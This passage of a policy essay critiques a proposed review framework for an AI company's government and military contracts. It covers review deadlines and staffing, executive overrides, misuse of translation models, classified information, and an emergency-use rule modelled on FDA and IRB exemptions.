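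The deadline also favours the sales team. If the reviewers neither object nor ask for more time within the first ten days, the company can sign. This protects customers from a body that never answers, but it also means that overloading the body can get a contract through. Members spend at least a fifth of their time on reviews, and the body has at least four full-time staff, so its capacity is equivalent to about 5.4 full-time people. Google says it evaluates hundreds of government opportunities a year. If 300 of them needed a review, the body could give each one about four days of one person's work, with no time left to recheck existing contracts. Turner would let the body request more staff, but keeping a contract on hold until the reviewers answer would be safer.

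People who want a veto will object that the body can only embarrass executives in front of their own staff. After Axon's ethics board voted against a trial of armed drones, the company's chief executive announced a larger plan anyway. Turner's proposal would make such a body harder to ignore or quietly abolish, because the company would have to give its AI staff 30 days' notice before dissolving it, and disclose any unresolved findings. But the chief scientist could still remove a member by giving the others a written explanation, and a chief executive who did not mind a high count of overrides could sign whatever he liked.

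Turner's categories can also miss dangerous work. He lists translation among the tasks clearly outside both standards and suitable for air-gapped networks. The army in the earlier example could therefore buy a translation model for its manuals and later use it on intercepted messages. Removing the model's other abilities would not prevent this, because the army would still be using it to translate. If the translations helped to select targets, the first standard would apply, but the company might not find out before the licence came up for renewal. Any two members of the review body can reopen a contract when they receive new information, but somebody would have to tell them that the army's use had changed.

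The law on handling secrets is also uncertain. Turner argues that a reviewer's unclassified opinion of a secret programme belongs to the company, so the government has no authority to classify it. This would let a cleared researcher warn colleagues who have no clearance. But the government might argue that even the warning reveals something secret, and the researcher would bear the risk of prosecution. The framework provides an outside lawyer and lets the researcher stay silent if that lawyer confirms a credible risk.

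### When there is no time to ask

The framework exempts automatic missile defence but has no general rule for emergencies. American medicine has such a rule for experimental treatments. A hospital's ethics board (institutional review board, or IRB) normally has to approve an experimental treatment before a patient receives it. Under the federal rule in eCFR's *Exemptions from IRB requirement* (1981), a doctor can use the treatment in an emergency without the board's approval, but has to report this to the board within five working days. The board must review any later use at the same hospital.

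Under the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Emergency Use of an Investigational Drug or Biologic* (1998), the exemption applies only when the patient's condition is life-threatening or severely debilitating, no acceptable standard treatment exists, and there is no time to get the board's approval. Telling the board beforehand does not count as approval, and the board cannot grant quick provisional approval. Unless the board meets and gives full approval, the doctor must rely on the exemption.

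The doctor still needs authorisation from the FDA, which can give it by telephone and has an emergency number for nights and weekends. The patient or a legal representative normally has to consent too. An AI company could likewise keep a reviewer on call, so that an embassy planning an evacuation on a Sunday could get an answer in an hour. Missile defence would still need approval in advance as a category.

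An AI company could adopt the rest of the rule almost unchanged. A customer facing an immediate threat to life could use a model in a new way once, report it within five working days, and wait for a review before doing it again. Five days is a third of the time Turner allows for reviewing routine contracts after signing. The FDA accepts that it would be wrong to deny a second patient emergency treatment only because the board had not had time to meet. A military rule would need similar flexibility for a crisis that lasts longer than a week.

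The comparison is weaker for targeting. An experimental drug is meant to help the patient who bears the risk and has usually agreed to it, whereas the people on a target list have no say. Doctors also treat one patient at a time, while an army could put thousands of intercepted messages through a model within an hour, long before its report was due. "One use" would therefore need a limit on the number of messages or hours. The company could also exclude target selection from the emergency rule, since uses that can kill the wrong person within minutes most need a check first.
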